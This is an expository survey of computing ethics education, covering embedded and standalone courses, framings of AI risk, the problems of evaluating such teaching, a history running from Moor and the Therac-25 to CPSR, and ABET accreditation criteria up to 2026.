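# Computing ethics teaching and how practitioners see AI risk

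## What computing ethics teaching is, and what it would mean for it to work

Computing ethics teaching is the part of a computing degree that covers how computer systems affect people and what responsibilities their builders have. Universities have offered it since the 1970s. The early courses covered ethical theories, professional codes and software failures. Bias and fairness became prominent topics in the second half of the 2010s, and some courses now cover the safety of advanced AI, including the possibility of human extinction. Professional societies and accreditation bodies write curriculum guidelines for the subject. Accreditation bodies are outside organisations, mainly ABET in the United States, that approve degree programmes if they meet published criteria.

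*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises the societies' 2023 guidelines as asking that students understand how society influences computing, how computing influences society, and where they fit in. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, which is that students should recognise the social problems that technology raises and feel able to do something about them.

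Lena is an invented student. In her second year, her machine learning lecturer spends one class on hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men. In her final year, she writes an essay on privacy law for a course on technology and society. Five years later she is a practitioner, someone who builds, researches or deploys computing systems for a living. Her team advises an AI company on whether to release a new general-purpose model. The testers cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a competitor is about to launch. Lena can recommend release, ask for more safeguards, press for a delay or refuse to sign.

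Companies do face this decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out this danger. Whether the class on hiring software or the essay on privacy influences what Lena recommends is a hard empirical question, because a colleague who never took an ethics course might recommend the same thing.

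### Standalone courses and embedded modules

Lena's final-year course was a standalone course, meaning it was devoted entirely to the ethics or social effects of computing. Such courses typically cover law, privacy, inequality, justice, human rights, fairness and transparency, according to *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of role-playing in ethics classes. The class on hiring software was an embedded module, a short ethics unit inside a technical course.

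A module takes its subject from the course it is part of. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which popularised the form, ethics specialists and computer scientists plan the module together. They pick an ethical problem that the technical material raises, introduce the concepts students need, and then run a debate or structured discussion. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), by Barbara Grosz and colleagues, describes the programme's first three semesters, in which fourteen courses took part. Students of data analysis discussed equality of opportunity in automated hiring, and students in a course on data systems discussed privacy. Modules usually last a single class session and sometimes less, according to the literature review in Dougherty's *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026).

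One argument for embedding ethics in technical courses is that teaching it separately reinforces students' belief that it isn't really part of computer science, a view that Abdalla and colleagues report is growing among scholars. Another is the worry, which Dougherty traces to the mid-2010s, that students did not apply what they learned in standalone ethics courses to their technical work. However, Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe in *AI ethics education*, a 2026 review of 43 publications, that embedded modules are easier to get past university administrators but limit ethics to a brief unit or a single assignment, while standalone courses tend to allow more sustained reflection. The effect of a single hour of ethics teaching would be hard to detect five years later, but that hour may be the only one every student gets if the technical course is compulsory and the ethics course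 is not.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the study of how AI affects people and society and how it should be built and used. Most courses mainly cover bias, privacy and accountability. AI safety is work on preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems, from ordinary failures to loss of human control. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

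AI ethics researchers also use the word "alignment". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) say the disagreement between the two fields is over alignment, which safety researchers treat as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat as a problem of justice. With hiring software, a safety researcher would ask whether the system reliably does what its designers specified, including on applications unlike those it was trained on. An ethics researcher would ask who wrote the specification, whose interests it serves, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

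The two fields still overlap. Researchers in both want to know why an opaque model produced a given output. Ethics researchers call this transparency and are concerned with people such as rejected applicants, while safety researchers call it interpretability and want to monitor and control the model. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and found common concerns about unsound benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. But almost all the papers on the lack of recourse against automated decisions came from ethics, and almost all those on collusion among AI agents came from safety.

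The fields mostly lack contact with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the papers, checked a subset by hand, and found that about 95% neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor connected its concerns with their own. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. That figure probably overstates how much the fields differ in subject matter, since their keyword count showed that about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both. Both studies also examined researchers rather than teaching. A lecturer can put both fields on one reading list, though a lecturer trained in one of them may well not.

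### Four framings of AI risk

A person's framing of AI risk is their view of which harms matter, who suffers them, who is responsible and what would fix them. Lena's colleagues could read the same test results with four different framings.

One colleague worries about malfunction, such as the model making up a drug dose or deleting a customer's files, which harms whoever relied on it. In this colleague's view, the engineers shipped unreliable work, and the remedy is better engineering and more testing. Another colleague thinks the model is reliable but worries about unfair treatment. An employer will use it to sort applications, and it will mark down the same people past employers did. In this view, the employer who bought the system shares responsibility with the people who chose the training data, and the remedies include outside audits, a right of appeal and a say for those affected.

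A third framing is misuse or concentration of power, in which the model works as its operator wishes but the operator's aims are harmful. A fraudster might use it to rob pensioners, or a government or company might use it to gain power that nobody else can check. People who see AI risk this way tend to favor restricted access, security and law. The last framing is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and everyone is a potential victim. The extreme case is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Responsibility falls on developers who build systems they cannot reliably steer, and proposed fixes range from alignment research to a halt in development.

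These framings overlap, and experts divide them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, which the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments, so someone who read only the newer edition would learn little about the unfair-treatment framing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a slow route to loss of control, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This resembles concentration of power, except that the power might not be held by any human. A practitioner who tells an interviewer that she worries about "safety" could mean any of the four framings, so the interviewer has to ask which harm she means and whom it would affect.

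### From teaching to conduct

The claim that Lena's education influenced her recommendation depends on four links, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: her university taught her something, her attitudes changed, her judgment in hypothetical cases changed, and her conduct at work changed.

To study the teaching itself, a researcher needs to observe lessons to see what happened in class, and set tests or assignments before and after to see what students took from it. Marks alone are weak evidence. Dougherty cites a review by Aadarsh Padiyath which found that students who see no value in an ethics unit and have no incentive but the grade tend to write what the marking scheme rewards without engaging with the questions.

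To show that teaching changed students' attitudes, a researcher has to ask them the same questions before and after it, ask similar students who were not taught, and ideally ask again a year or more later. Many studies do only the first of these. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) surveyed a single group before and after its modules. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) used the same design over a thirteen-week course and states that its results are not causal evidence. A scandal in the news or another course in the same term could also have changed the answers. Attitudes can also shift in ways teachers would not want, for instance towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems.

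A fair test of judgment gives students cases that the course did not cover and has their answers scored by markers who do not know which students took the course. Even a good result does not show that students would act the same way at work, because a student who writes that she would delay a release does not have to face a manager about the missed launch date.

Evidence about conduct has to come from real decisions, such as concerns raised, projects declined or releases held back, and it needs a comparison with similar people who had different teaching. Very little such evidence exists. Padiyath and colleagues asked respondents with industry experience whether they had met ethical concerns at work and, if so, whether they had acted on them. Abdalla and colleagues studied job searches, which they regard as typically the first significant ethical decision of a computing career, and compared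 the concerns students expressed with the companies they had applied to. Both studies still depend on what respondents chose to report, though people are probably less able to flatter themselves when listing companies than when rating their own courage. Surveys are the most common method in the wider literature. Of the 43 publications that Hillis and colleagues reviewed, 15 used a survey or questionnaire, 6 an assignment or exam and 3 student interviews, and studies of behaviour were rare.

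Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. Lena may have learned a great deal, changed her mind and reasoned well, yet act no differently because her company gives her team no real say. Unchanged conduct is therefore poor evidence that the teaching achieved nothing. Teaching can also skip a link. For example, an engineer who remembers from class how to file a formal objection might file one without any change in her attitudes.

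### What syllabuses can show

A syllabus study collects course outlines and counts or codes the topics in them. It is the usual way to find out what universities teach, and few methods compare many courses with so little effort. But instructors write syllabuses before the term begins, so the class may never reach a listed topic. A listing for "fairness" may also mean five weeks of work or one optional reading. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) say of their own findings that a topic's presence does not indicate the level at which it is taught.

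Their study also shows that findings depend heavily on which syllabuses a researcher can get. They gathered 24 from 16 American institutions, mostly from public websites, because asking for them directly brought in very few. Eighteen were for graduate courses. Coding the syllabuses can also introduce errors. At one stage, the language model they used to find themes produced a count of syllabuses larger than the sample, and they checked its counts by hand.

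Surveys of how many institutions teach computing ethics don't yet show a trend, because they measure different things. Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Stavrakakis and colleagues, who polled European faculty, for the figure that 38% of institutions teach computing ethics as a standalone course. Dougherty reports that Weichert and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 250 programmes required a standalone ethics course, and that Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) found that 55% of 100 American programmes required some ethics instruction. Weichert and colleagues left out embedded modules, while Barkhuff and Zegura counted them. The 2021 figure covers what institutions taught rather than what they required, and it comes from a different continent. To measure a trend, someone would have to apply one counting rule to comparable programmes in different years.

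Reviews of published studies are not a census of what universities do, either. Hillis and colleagues found embedded teaching in 23 of their 43 publications and standalone teaching in 11. *Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (2026), which reviewed 25 studies from 2021 to May 2025, classed most of the teaching as "course level". The two reviews searched different literature and used different labels.

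### Self-report and self-selection

Two further problems affect almost every study of whether the teaching works. One is self-report, which means measuring what people say about themselves rather than observing what they do. The other is self-selection, which distorts results when people who choose a course already differ from those who do not.

An invented example shows how they combine. Of 200 students, 100 take an optional ethics course. A researcher asks all 200, when they start the degree and again when they graduate, whether they would raise a safety concern at work. Each of them later comes across a serious concern, and company records show who raised it.

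| | Took the course (of 100) | Did not (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes on entry | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Said yes at graduation | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Raised the concern at work | 24 | 22 | 2 |

Someone who surveyed students only at graduation would find a gap of 20 points and might credit the course with all of it. Fifteen of those points were there before anyone attended a class. The course-takers rose by 10 points and the others by 5, so the course accounts for about 5 points, but only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. At work the gap shrinks to 2 points, and some of that may again reflect who chose the course. Most of those who said they would speak up did not. The course may only have taught its students which answer sounds right, an effect survey researchers call social desirability bias.

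Comparing students' answers on entry and at graduation removes part of the self-selection. Assigning students to the course at random would deal with it properly, but universities rarely do that. A compulsory course helps if a similar group of students did not have to take it. Students also select themselves by choosing whether to answer the survey. Abdalla and colleagues warn that people who complete unpaid surveys are often more socially engaged than those who ignore them, and they told participants only that the survey would help educators understand students' job-search preferences.

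*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides data on the gap between self-report and performance in a neighbouring subject. It tested a workshop on using AI chatbots critically in a science task. Among 116 students, self-reported views and skills concerning AI had essentially no correlation with the quality of their final answers (r = 0.01). The workshop's effects were clearer in how students used the chatbot than in what they said about themselves. The task did not involve ethics, so the correlation can't be applied to ethics teaching, but the study does suggest that self-reports can miss a real effect as well as indicate one that doesn't exist.

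Even an honest answer may not show what causes what. Padiyath and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel able to act on ethical problems may act more often, or that acting may make people feel more able. They also asked about ethics courses with a single yes-or-no question, which may miss students like Lena, a second-year student whose only ethics teaching so far was one class in a course on another subject.

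## 1972 to 1996: ethical theories, professional codes and software failures

Computer professionals argued about their social responsibilities well before universities taught the subject. In 1958, contributors to a trade journal debated whether a faulty part in a missile-warning computer could destroy civilization, and whether engineers should refuse to work on such machines. By the early 1970s some universities had courses on questions like these. Shneiderman's *Computer Science Education and Social Relevance* described one in which undergraduates had to propose and carry out a project that could directly benefit people. Horowitz, Morgan and Shaw's *Computers and society* (1972) gave a topic-by-topic outline that other departments could copy. It divided the impact of computers into political, economic, cultural, social and moral parts, and its topics included computerized credit, military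 uses and a scientist's duties to employers and society.

Their outline had no unit on ethical theory, which entered computing courses from philosophy a few years later. Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics in 1976 when he noticed that cases involving computers often raised new ethical questions. He decided that these questions needed their own branch of applied ethics, named it "computer ethics" and developed a university course in it. According to Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), he also ran workshops across America and published a starter kit for teachers. Maner modeled the field on medical ethics, in which philosophers apply general theories and decision procedures to hard cases. This helps explain why so many later computing courses opened with ethical theory.

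### Moor's argument and Johnson's textbook

It was not obvious that computing needed an ethics of its own. If someone steals an office computer, ordinary ethics and law already cover the case. The philosopher James Moor accepted this, but in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) he argued that many other cases are different. His argument has five steps:

1. A computer can do any task that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps connecting them. Moor called this "logical malleability".
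2. Since logic applies everywhere, people will find uses for computers almost everywhere.
3. Computers at first do existing jobs, but later become part of an activity and change what it is. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while more than half the states were still voting. People had been asking how efficiently computers count votes, and now they had to ask what a fair election is.
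4. Such changes give people choices that no existing rule covers, which Moor called a policy vacuum. Often people also lack the concepts they would need to write a rule. Before deciding how the law should protect a program, for example, they have to decide whether a program is an idea, a piece of writing or a process.
5. Computer ethics is the work of clarifying those concepts and then writing and justifying the policies, so it matters in practice.

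The third step was a forecast, which Moor called a conjecture, so he added an independent argument that users rarely see what a computer is doing. A programmer at a bank can secretly collect the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounds its interest payments. A program can also contain value judgments that its users never notice. American Airlines' reservation system, for instance, sometimes recommended the company's own flights when a rival's were better. Some calculations are too long for anyone to check, which becomes serious when the military uses computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Moor thought that making such decisions without computers might be even more dangerous, so society needed a policy on when to trust them.

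Deborah Johnson published the first major textbook, *Computer Ethics*, in the same year. It opened with utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Kantianism, which judges them by duties. A chapter on professional ethics followed, and then four on liability for faulty programs, privacy, power and the ownership of software. The book became the standard text. Johnson and Maner disagreed about how new the problems were. She thought computers raised new versions of familiar questions about property, privacy and responsibility. Maner argued in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996) that the field needed problems of its own to justify it, and that its usefulness for moral education was not enough. Philosophers didn't settle the matter. Floridi and Sanders, in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, later counted five positions on it, including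 the view that the field can have no foundation.

Moor's argument was useful to teachers because they could ask students to find a gap in the rules, clarify the concepts, propose a policy and defend it. It is less helpful on what an individual engineer should do while the gap remains. Lena, the practitioner deciding whether to recommend a model's release, is in such a policy vacuum and has to sign or refuse before anyone has filled it.

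### What a typical course contained

*Teaching Computer Ethics* (1992), edited by Bynum, Maner and Fodor, is the fullest account of how people taught the subject in these years. It collects papers from a 1991 conference. One of its contributors, Donald Gotterbarn, reported that the most common approach was a section of an introductory survey course rather than a standalone course. Standalone courses commonly began with theory, moved on to professional codes and then applied both to cases.

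C. Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz described one such course, which was compulsory for first-year students at George Washington University in 1990–91. The first three weeks covered the history of computing, moral theory and professional codes. Students placed their own values on a chart of four philosophical outlooks (idealist, realist, pragmatist and existentialist) and compared the codes of four professional societies. Most of the remaining weeks covered one topic each, such as privacy, artificial intelligence, the workplace, computer crime or software reliability. Each class began with an hour's lecture, and then undergraduates who had already taken the course led hour-long discussions in groups of about seven. Students also had to read a science fiction story and analyse the ethics of its technology.

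Bynum had taught theory-first courses with some success but came to prefer starting with a troubling case, because students then wanted the theory when he introduced it. *Description of Graduate Seminar on Social Analysis of Computing* (Kling, 1990) outlines a course at the University of California, Irvine, on understanding the social effects of computer systems.

The codes came from professional societies, above all the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Bynum's history dates the ACM's first code to 1973, while Baecker, in *Must computer science students learn about ethics?*, dates it to 1972. The ACM replaced it in 1992 with 24 imperatives. Members had to avoid harming others, respect privacy and evaluate systems thoroughly, including their risks. An engineer who found a serious danger had to report it, and if her superiors did nothing, she might have to blow the whistle. The 1992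 code gave teachers a clear duty to discuss, but it did not settle how much risk was acceptable. Researchers tested only much later whether reading an ACM code changes anyone's decisions.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer patients. In a 1988 article that Bynum and colleagues reprinted, the computer scientist Keith Miller proposed teaching the case in a course on computer systems. He relied on a 1986 press report, so his account shows what a class of the time would have heard.

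The machine worked in two modes. In X-ray mode, a powerful electron beam hit a heavy metal plate, which gave off the X-rays that treated the patient. In electron mode, the machine moved the plate out of the way and aimed a much weaker beam directly at the patient. If a technician selected X-ray mode by mistake and corrected the entry with the up-arrow key instead of retyping it, the software could, under certain conditions, withdraw the plate without reducing the power, and the patient received the full beam. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", which nobody understood at the time.

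A machine gave a patient a fatal overdose on March 21, 1986. Technicians and doctors examined it and declared it safe, but it gave another patient a fatal dose on April 11. No one found the fault until after the second overdose.

Miller asked students when a bug becomes unethical, and what responsibility belonged to the programmer, the programmer's manager, the manufacturer, the hospitals, the technicians who ran the machine, and the engineers who tested it between the accidents. He did not give an answer. Gotterbarn objected to teaching through disasters like this, partly because a mistake is unintentional and so seems to have little to do with ethical decisions. That may be fair to the programmer, who did not choose to write the bug, but it is less convincing for the people who knew about an unexplained injury after March 21 and decided to go on treating patients.

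The manufacturer said the machine had given tens of thousands of treatments without such an accident, and Miller suggested that this was why people attributed the first injury to some freak event. But a fault that appears only after a rare sequence of keystrokes can stay hidden through any number of ordinary treatments. Miller told his readers that testing is always incomplete and that they should consider the ethical implications.

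Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a much fuller investigation in 1993 that changed how the case was understood. They documented six overdoses between 1985 and 1987 and showed that the manufacturer had removed hardware safety devices that earlier models had. The previous model's software contained the same editing fault, but its hardware prevented the fault from hurting anyone. On this account, the main failure was the decision by managers and designers to rely on software alone to protect patients, rather than one programmer's mistake.

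Either way, the case teaches the malfunction framing of risk, in which the remedy is better engineering. Teachers also had cases closer to what later courses called bias. In one of Miller's fictional examples, a consultant discovers that a hospital program lists patients waiting for organ transplants alphabetically, twenty to a screen, which favors those whose names come first.

### Nuclear war and missile defence

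Some computer scientists of the period worried about software that could help kill millions. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started a mailing list about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace CPSR's first decade through archives and interviews. Members disagreed about whether to call military computing immoral or unworkable. They mostly argued that it was unworkable, because they had the expertise to judge that.

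CPSR's main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a system to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically, which President Reagan announced in 1983. CPSR argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust, and that nobody could test it properly before a real attack. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the project's advisory panel, came to a similar conclusion and resigned in 1985. He wrote that the project could not meet its stated goals and that the money was swaying his fellow panel members, and he set out his technical reasons in a series of reports. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research, so his judgment was hard to dismiss as pacifism.

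CPSR also opposed a military programme in artificial intelligence. In 1984, three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that AI systems might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, and so should not make decisions where an error could be devastating. AI safety researchers now make a similar argument about systems that meet conditions unlike those they were trained on. But CPSR feared that a computer failure or a human error would start a nuclear war, not that an AI system would escape human control.

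In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some students and staff confided in it, and some psychiatrists took it as a sign that automated therapy was coming. Weizenbaum was appalled. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned against giving computers work that calls for human judgment, even if they could do it without malfunctioning.

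All of this reached teaching materials unevenly. Miller proposed missile defence as a case for the course on data structures and algorithms, with an article by Parnas among the readings. He wanted students to separate technical judgments from moral ones, and to say whether someone who thought the project fatally flawed could still take a job on it. In 1990 CPSR published a collection of syllabuses, edited by Batya Friedman and Terry Winograd, that included computers in the military as a topic. Martin and Holz required each student to choose at least one title from a list that included Weizenbaum's book. But Johnson's textbook had no chapter on war, which Bynum listed among its shortcomings. War was also missing from the fourteen weekly topics at George Washington University, although one week covered software on which society critically depends.

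These proposals, reading lists and outlines show that teachers who wanted to discuss catastrophe had material for it, usually framed as a question about whether software is reliable, but we do not know from them how many students ever discussed nuclear war in a computing class. Friedman's own experience suggests that a student's concern might not get far. She asked her colleagues what they would say to a student who wanted to work in robotics but not on "smart" bombs, and admitted that she had been left silent herself because she knew of no non-military options.

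Finn and DuPont report that CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 1,800 by 1995. As the Cold War ended, the organisation turned towards privacy and civil liberties, supported by a $275,000 donation. Accreditors and curriculum committees began asking for ethics teaching in 1990 and 1991, just as fear of nuclear war was receding. This timing may partly explain why catastrophe remained a minor topic in the courses that followed.

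### Who should teach it

Courses that began with ethical theory suited philosophers, but Gotterbarn, who had a doctorate in ethics and had become a software developer, argued that computing students did not need a philosopher to teach them ethics. In his view, students who meet several competing theories conclude that ethics is a matter of opinion. He also thought the theories disagree more about why an action is right than about which action is right, so a lecturer could learn enough of them in a few hours of reading. He believed students needed professional standards and technical knowledge.

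One of his examples supports the last point. A team is building a system to redraw ambulance districts, using records of how long each journey took. Many journeys have no time recorded, and most of these were the most urgent cases, in which the paramedic was too busy keeping the patient alive to write anything down. A programmer might be tempted to discard the incomplete records, which would leave out those urgent cases. A student who knows only ethical theory could easily miss this problem, because missing data doesn't look like a moral question.

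Martin and Holz also wanted computer science departments to teach computing ethics, but they wanted to keep the ethical theory. They accused Gotterbarn of assuming either that computing students could not handle philosophy or that ethical questions had right answers that a lecturer could give. They warned that a lecturer with no grounding in ethics might present personal opinions as the right answers. Miller thought computing lecturers should raise ethical questions but leave the most careful reasoning to people trained in ethics, ideally by teaching alongside someone who is.

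Neither side had much evidence. Martin and Holz reported that their first-year students coped well with theory and often enjoyed it, but this was the teachers' own impression. Gotterbarn cited research by the psychologist James Rest, which he took to show that discussing cases works best when professor and students talk as peers. He inferred that the professor should not be an ethics specialist, but that doesn't follow, since a philosopher can also lead a discussion among peers. A real test would have compared similar students taught by each kind of lecturer.

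Gotterbarn came unusually close to observing conduct. In one of his courses, students played employees of an imaginary consulting company with a $600,000 contract for an information service. He secretly instructed team leaders to change their part of the program without telling anyone. One change showed IBM's share price as four dollars too low for an hour every Thursday, and another skimmed ten cents a share from customers. One year he learned that a student had not made her change, and he "fired" her in front of the class, by prior arrangement with her. The leaders who had complied were not pleased when he pointed out their part in it. He did not report how many complied, and students may be more or less willing to obey a professor who grades them than a manager. Still, he could observe what students did under instruction, which he could not have done by assigning an essay on whistleblowing.

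### Spreading ethics across the curriculum

By the mid-1990s Martin, Miller and Gotterbarn were working together on ImpactCS, a project to put ethics and social impact into courses throughout the computer science degree. ImpactCS's *Consequences of Computing* named three obstacles. Nobody had clearly defined the core content, lecturers lacked material that would fit into existing courses, and most lecturers lacked the expertise to teach the subject and did not realize it was needed.

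The project's steering committee defined the content with a grid. One side listed ethical issues, the other listed levels of social analysis, and a further dimension was left open for whatever technology a course covered. For instance, a lecturer on databases could take privacy as the issue and ask what a particular design would mean for an individual patient and for the hospital. Professional responsibility was to come up under every topic. In the dispute over teachers, the committee wanted lecturers to approach these questions as computing professionals, not as philosophers or social scientists.

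Many computer scientists replied that this was not computer science. When Miller promoted the idea, colleagues asked him what he would take out to make room. He answered that nothing had to go, because the ethical questions were already inside the technical ones. In another of his cases, two partners designing a computer-controlled car brake disagree about adding an extra bit to detect errors, which would make the brake safer but perhaps too expensive to sell. Any lecture on error detection has to explain the extra bit's drawbacks and benefits, so asking how much safety is worth takes only a few more minutes.

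This is persuasive for single cases but less so for a whole programme. Martin and Holz's plan, which combined a first-year course, cases in later courses and an ethics component in the final project, needed about 30 hours. It also depended on lecturers who had shown little interest. Bynum found that his computer science colleagues much preferred that somebody else offer a separate course while they carried on as before. The problem extended beyond the United States. Krogstie and Sindre found in *Introducing Social and Ethical Concern in the Computer Science Curriculum* that ethics received very little attention in computing at the Norwegian Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum favoured discussion inside technical courses because a separate ethics course gave other professors an excuse to skip the subject, but he recognised that a crowded technical syllabus could leave no room for it either.

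## Accreditation and curriculum guidelines, from the 1980s to 2026

Accreditation bodies and professional societies put pressure on computer science departments that preferred to leave ethics to others. Accreditation bodies could refuse to approve a degree that did not cover ethics, and professional societies included it in the model curricula that many departments use as a guide. In the United States, both had begun asking for ethics teaching by 1991, but they let departments decide how much time to spend on it, who should teach it and whether to give it its own course.

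### How accreditation works

American accreditors have accredited computer science degrees since 1985, according to *An Analysis of the Math Requirements of 199 CS BS/BA Degrees* (2024). The Computer Science Accreditation Board (CSAB) did this at first. ABET, which already accredited engineering degrees, later took over, and CSAB now leads the drafting of ABET's computing criteria.

A department that wants accreditation writes a long report on its own programme. A visiting team then checks the report, looks at student work and interviews staff and students. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027*, the department must demonstrate clearly that it meets every criterion. Accreditation is voluntary, though, and many computer science departments do without it. ABET had accredited only 83 of the 199 degrees in the mathematics survey, so its ethics requirements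 did not apply to the other 116.

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, require graduates to be able to recognise their "professional responsibilities" and use law and ethics to reach "informed judgments" about computing work. The curriculum must also cover the local and global effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET specifies topics but not courses, so a department can meet both requirements with a standalone course, modules inside technical courses, or a mixture.

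Suppose Lena, the invented practitioner, took an accredited degree. Her department might have used her final-year privacy essay as its evidence. It would have written a marking scheme, set a target (for example, that 80% of students reach a satisfactory standard), and changed the course if too few did. The essay had nothing to do with AI, but privacy law is an acceptable subject for an informed judgment.

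The checks on students also stop at graduation. ABET requires each programme to publish objectives for what its graduates should attain within a few years of leaving, but the programme only has to review those objectives periodically, not find out whether graduates met them. A department could have an excellent record on the ethics outcome without knowing whether any of its graduates had ever raised a concern at work. Abdalla and colleagues note that efforts to expand ethics teaching generally assume that practitioners who know more about ethics will act more ethically, and ABET's system depends on the same assumption.

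### From what was taught to what was learned

The early criteria required a programme to show that its courses gave enough coverage to the social and ethical implications of computing, much as they required coverage of programming languages. An evaluator could check this by reading the syllabuses.

In 1997, ABET began to emphasise "what was learned, not what was taught", a phrase that *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes from an earlier paper on the criteria. The engineering criteria changed first, and the computing criteria followed in the next decade. There is a good argument for the change, since a lecture on professional codes proves very little if students forget it by the following week. The change also gave departments room to experiment, but there is no longer a minimum. A department can satisfy an outcome with a whole course or with one well-chosen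 assignment, and someone reading the criteria can't tell which to expect.

The outcome has changed from requiring knowledge to requiring judgment. *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models* (2023) quotes an earlier version, which required an understanding of "professional, ethical, legal, security, and social issues and responsibilities". A student could meet that by explaining what whistleblowing is. The current version requires informed judgments, so in principle she should be able to say whether a particular engineer ought to blow the whistle, and why. The requirement still covers only judgment in coursework.

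One recent addition, which deals more directly with conduct, requires every computing degree to include a substantial project or experience in which students can apply "professional dispositions". ABET defines these as "behaviors desired in the workplace" but does not specify who must desire them, and a manager about to miss a launch date and an ethics lecturer might have different behaviours in mind.

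Accreditation probably causes some ethics teaching that would not otherwise happen. *Applying Standards* calls it a major reason why degrees include ethics or professional responsibility at all, but does not compare accredited degrees with similar unaccredited ones.

### The diversity wording that computing never quite adopted

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2023* proposed a different ethics outcome, in which graduates' judgments take into account "legal, ethical, diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility principles". The proposal appears in a separate section at the end of the document, but Weichert and colleagues quote it as a rule in force. The outcome that applied to programmes at the time mentioned only legal and ethical principles.

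The proposal dates from October 2022. ABET invited comments until June 2023 and could have applied the new wording from the 2024–25 reviews, but did not. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2023), which governed those reviews, leaves the ethics outcome unchanged and includes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) only in a note on definitions. Its list of required topics omits the proposed topic on designing software for diverse groups of users.

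ABET (2024) tried again that October, adopting DEI wording for the curriculum in engineering, engineering technology and the applied and natural sciences, to take effect in 2025–26. For computing, it only put similar wording out for comment. In February 2025, Moody (2025) reported in Inside Higher Ed's *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards* that ABET's board had removed every reference to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from its criteria. In an email seen by the outlet, ABET officials cited heightened scrutiny of higher education and recent government directives and legislation.

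ABET removed the references to DEI in 2025, but this changed little of what computing students had to learn. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2024), which applied to reviews in 2025–26, no longer contain the note on DEI definitions. The rule that laboratories and equipment be "available, accessible, and systematically maintained" no longer includes the word "accessible". The criteria add a definition of a "respectful environment", but ABET had proposed it in 2023, so it was not simply a substitute for the deleted terms. The wording of the ethics outcome did not change.

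The removal also left programmes free to teach about bias. ABET's criteria for data science degrees still require "data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness". Its criteria for computer science degrees have no equivalent, so accredited programmes need not teach algorithmic fairness to computer science students, even those who will build the same hiring software as data science graduates.

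### Criteria for AI degrees

Until recently ABET had no criteria written for degrees in AI. In October 2024 it made CSAB the lead society for such degrees, and a year later it published draft criteria for comment. The draft requires at least 42 semester credit hours of AI coursework covering seven fundamental topics, one of which is "Ethics and responsible AI". It does not define that phrase or set a minimum time for the topic.

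ABET's computing commission approved the AI criteria in July 2026. CSAB (2026) expected a final vote on 6 November and said the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. Programmes will therefore not be reviewed under them before then, and it will be some years before their graduates are making decisions about AI models.

Most practitioners who studied computing have degrees with other names, and the requirements for those degrees are weaker. An accredited computer science degree does not have to include any AI. ABET had been considering requiring substantial coverage of it, but after reading the public comments, the CSAB board voted in February 2025 not to go ahead (CSAB, 2025). The same proposed changes would have required some exposure to sustainable computing.

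A July 2026 proposal would add the responsible use of AI to the required topics for every accredited computing degree and define "professional responsibilities", a phrase used in the ethics outcome but not yet defined (CSAB, 2026). ABET will decide on it in autumn 2027. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how departments interpret "responsible use". They could meet the requirement by teaching students not to paste confidential code into a chatbot, which is useful advice but has little to do with deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

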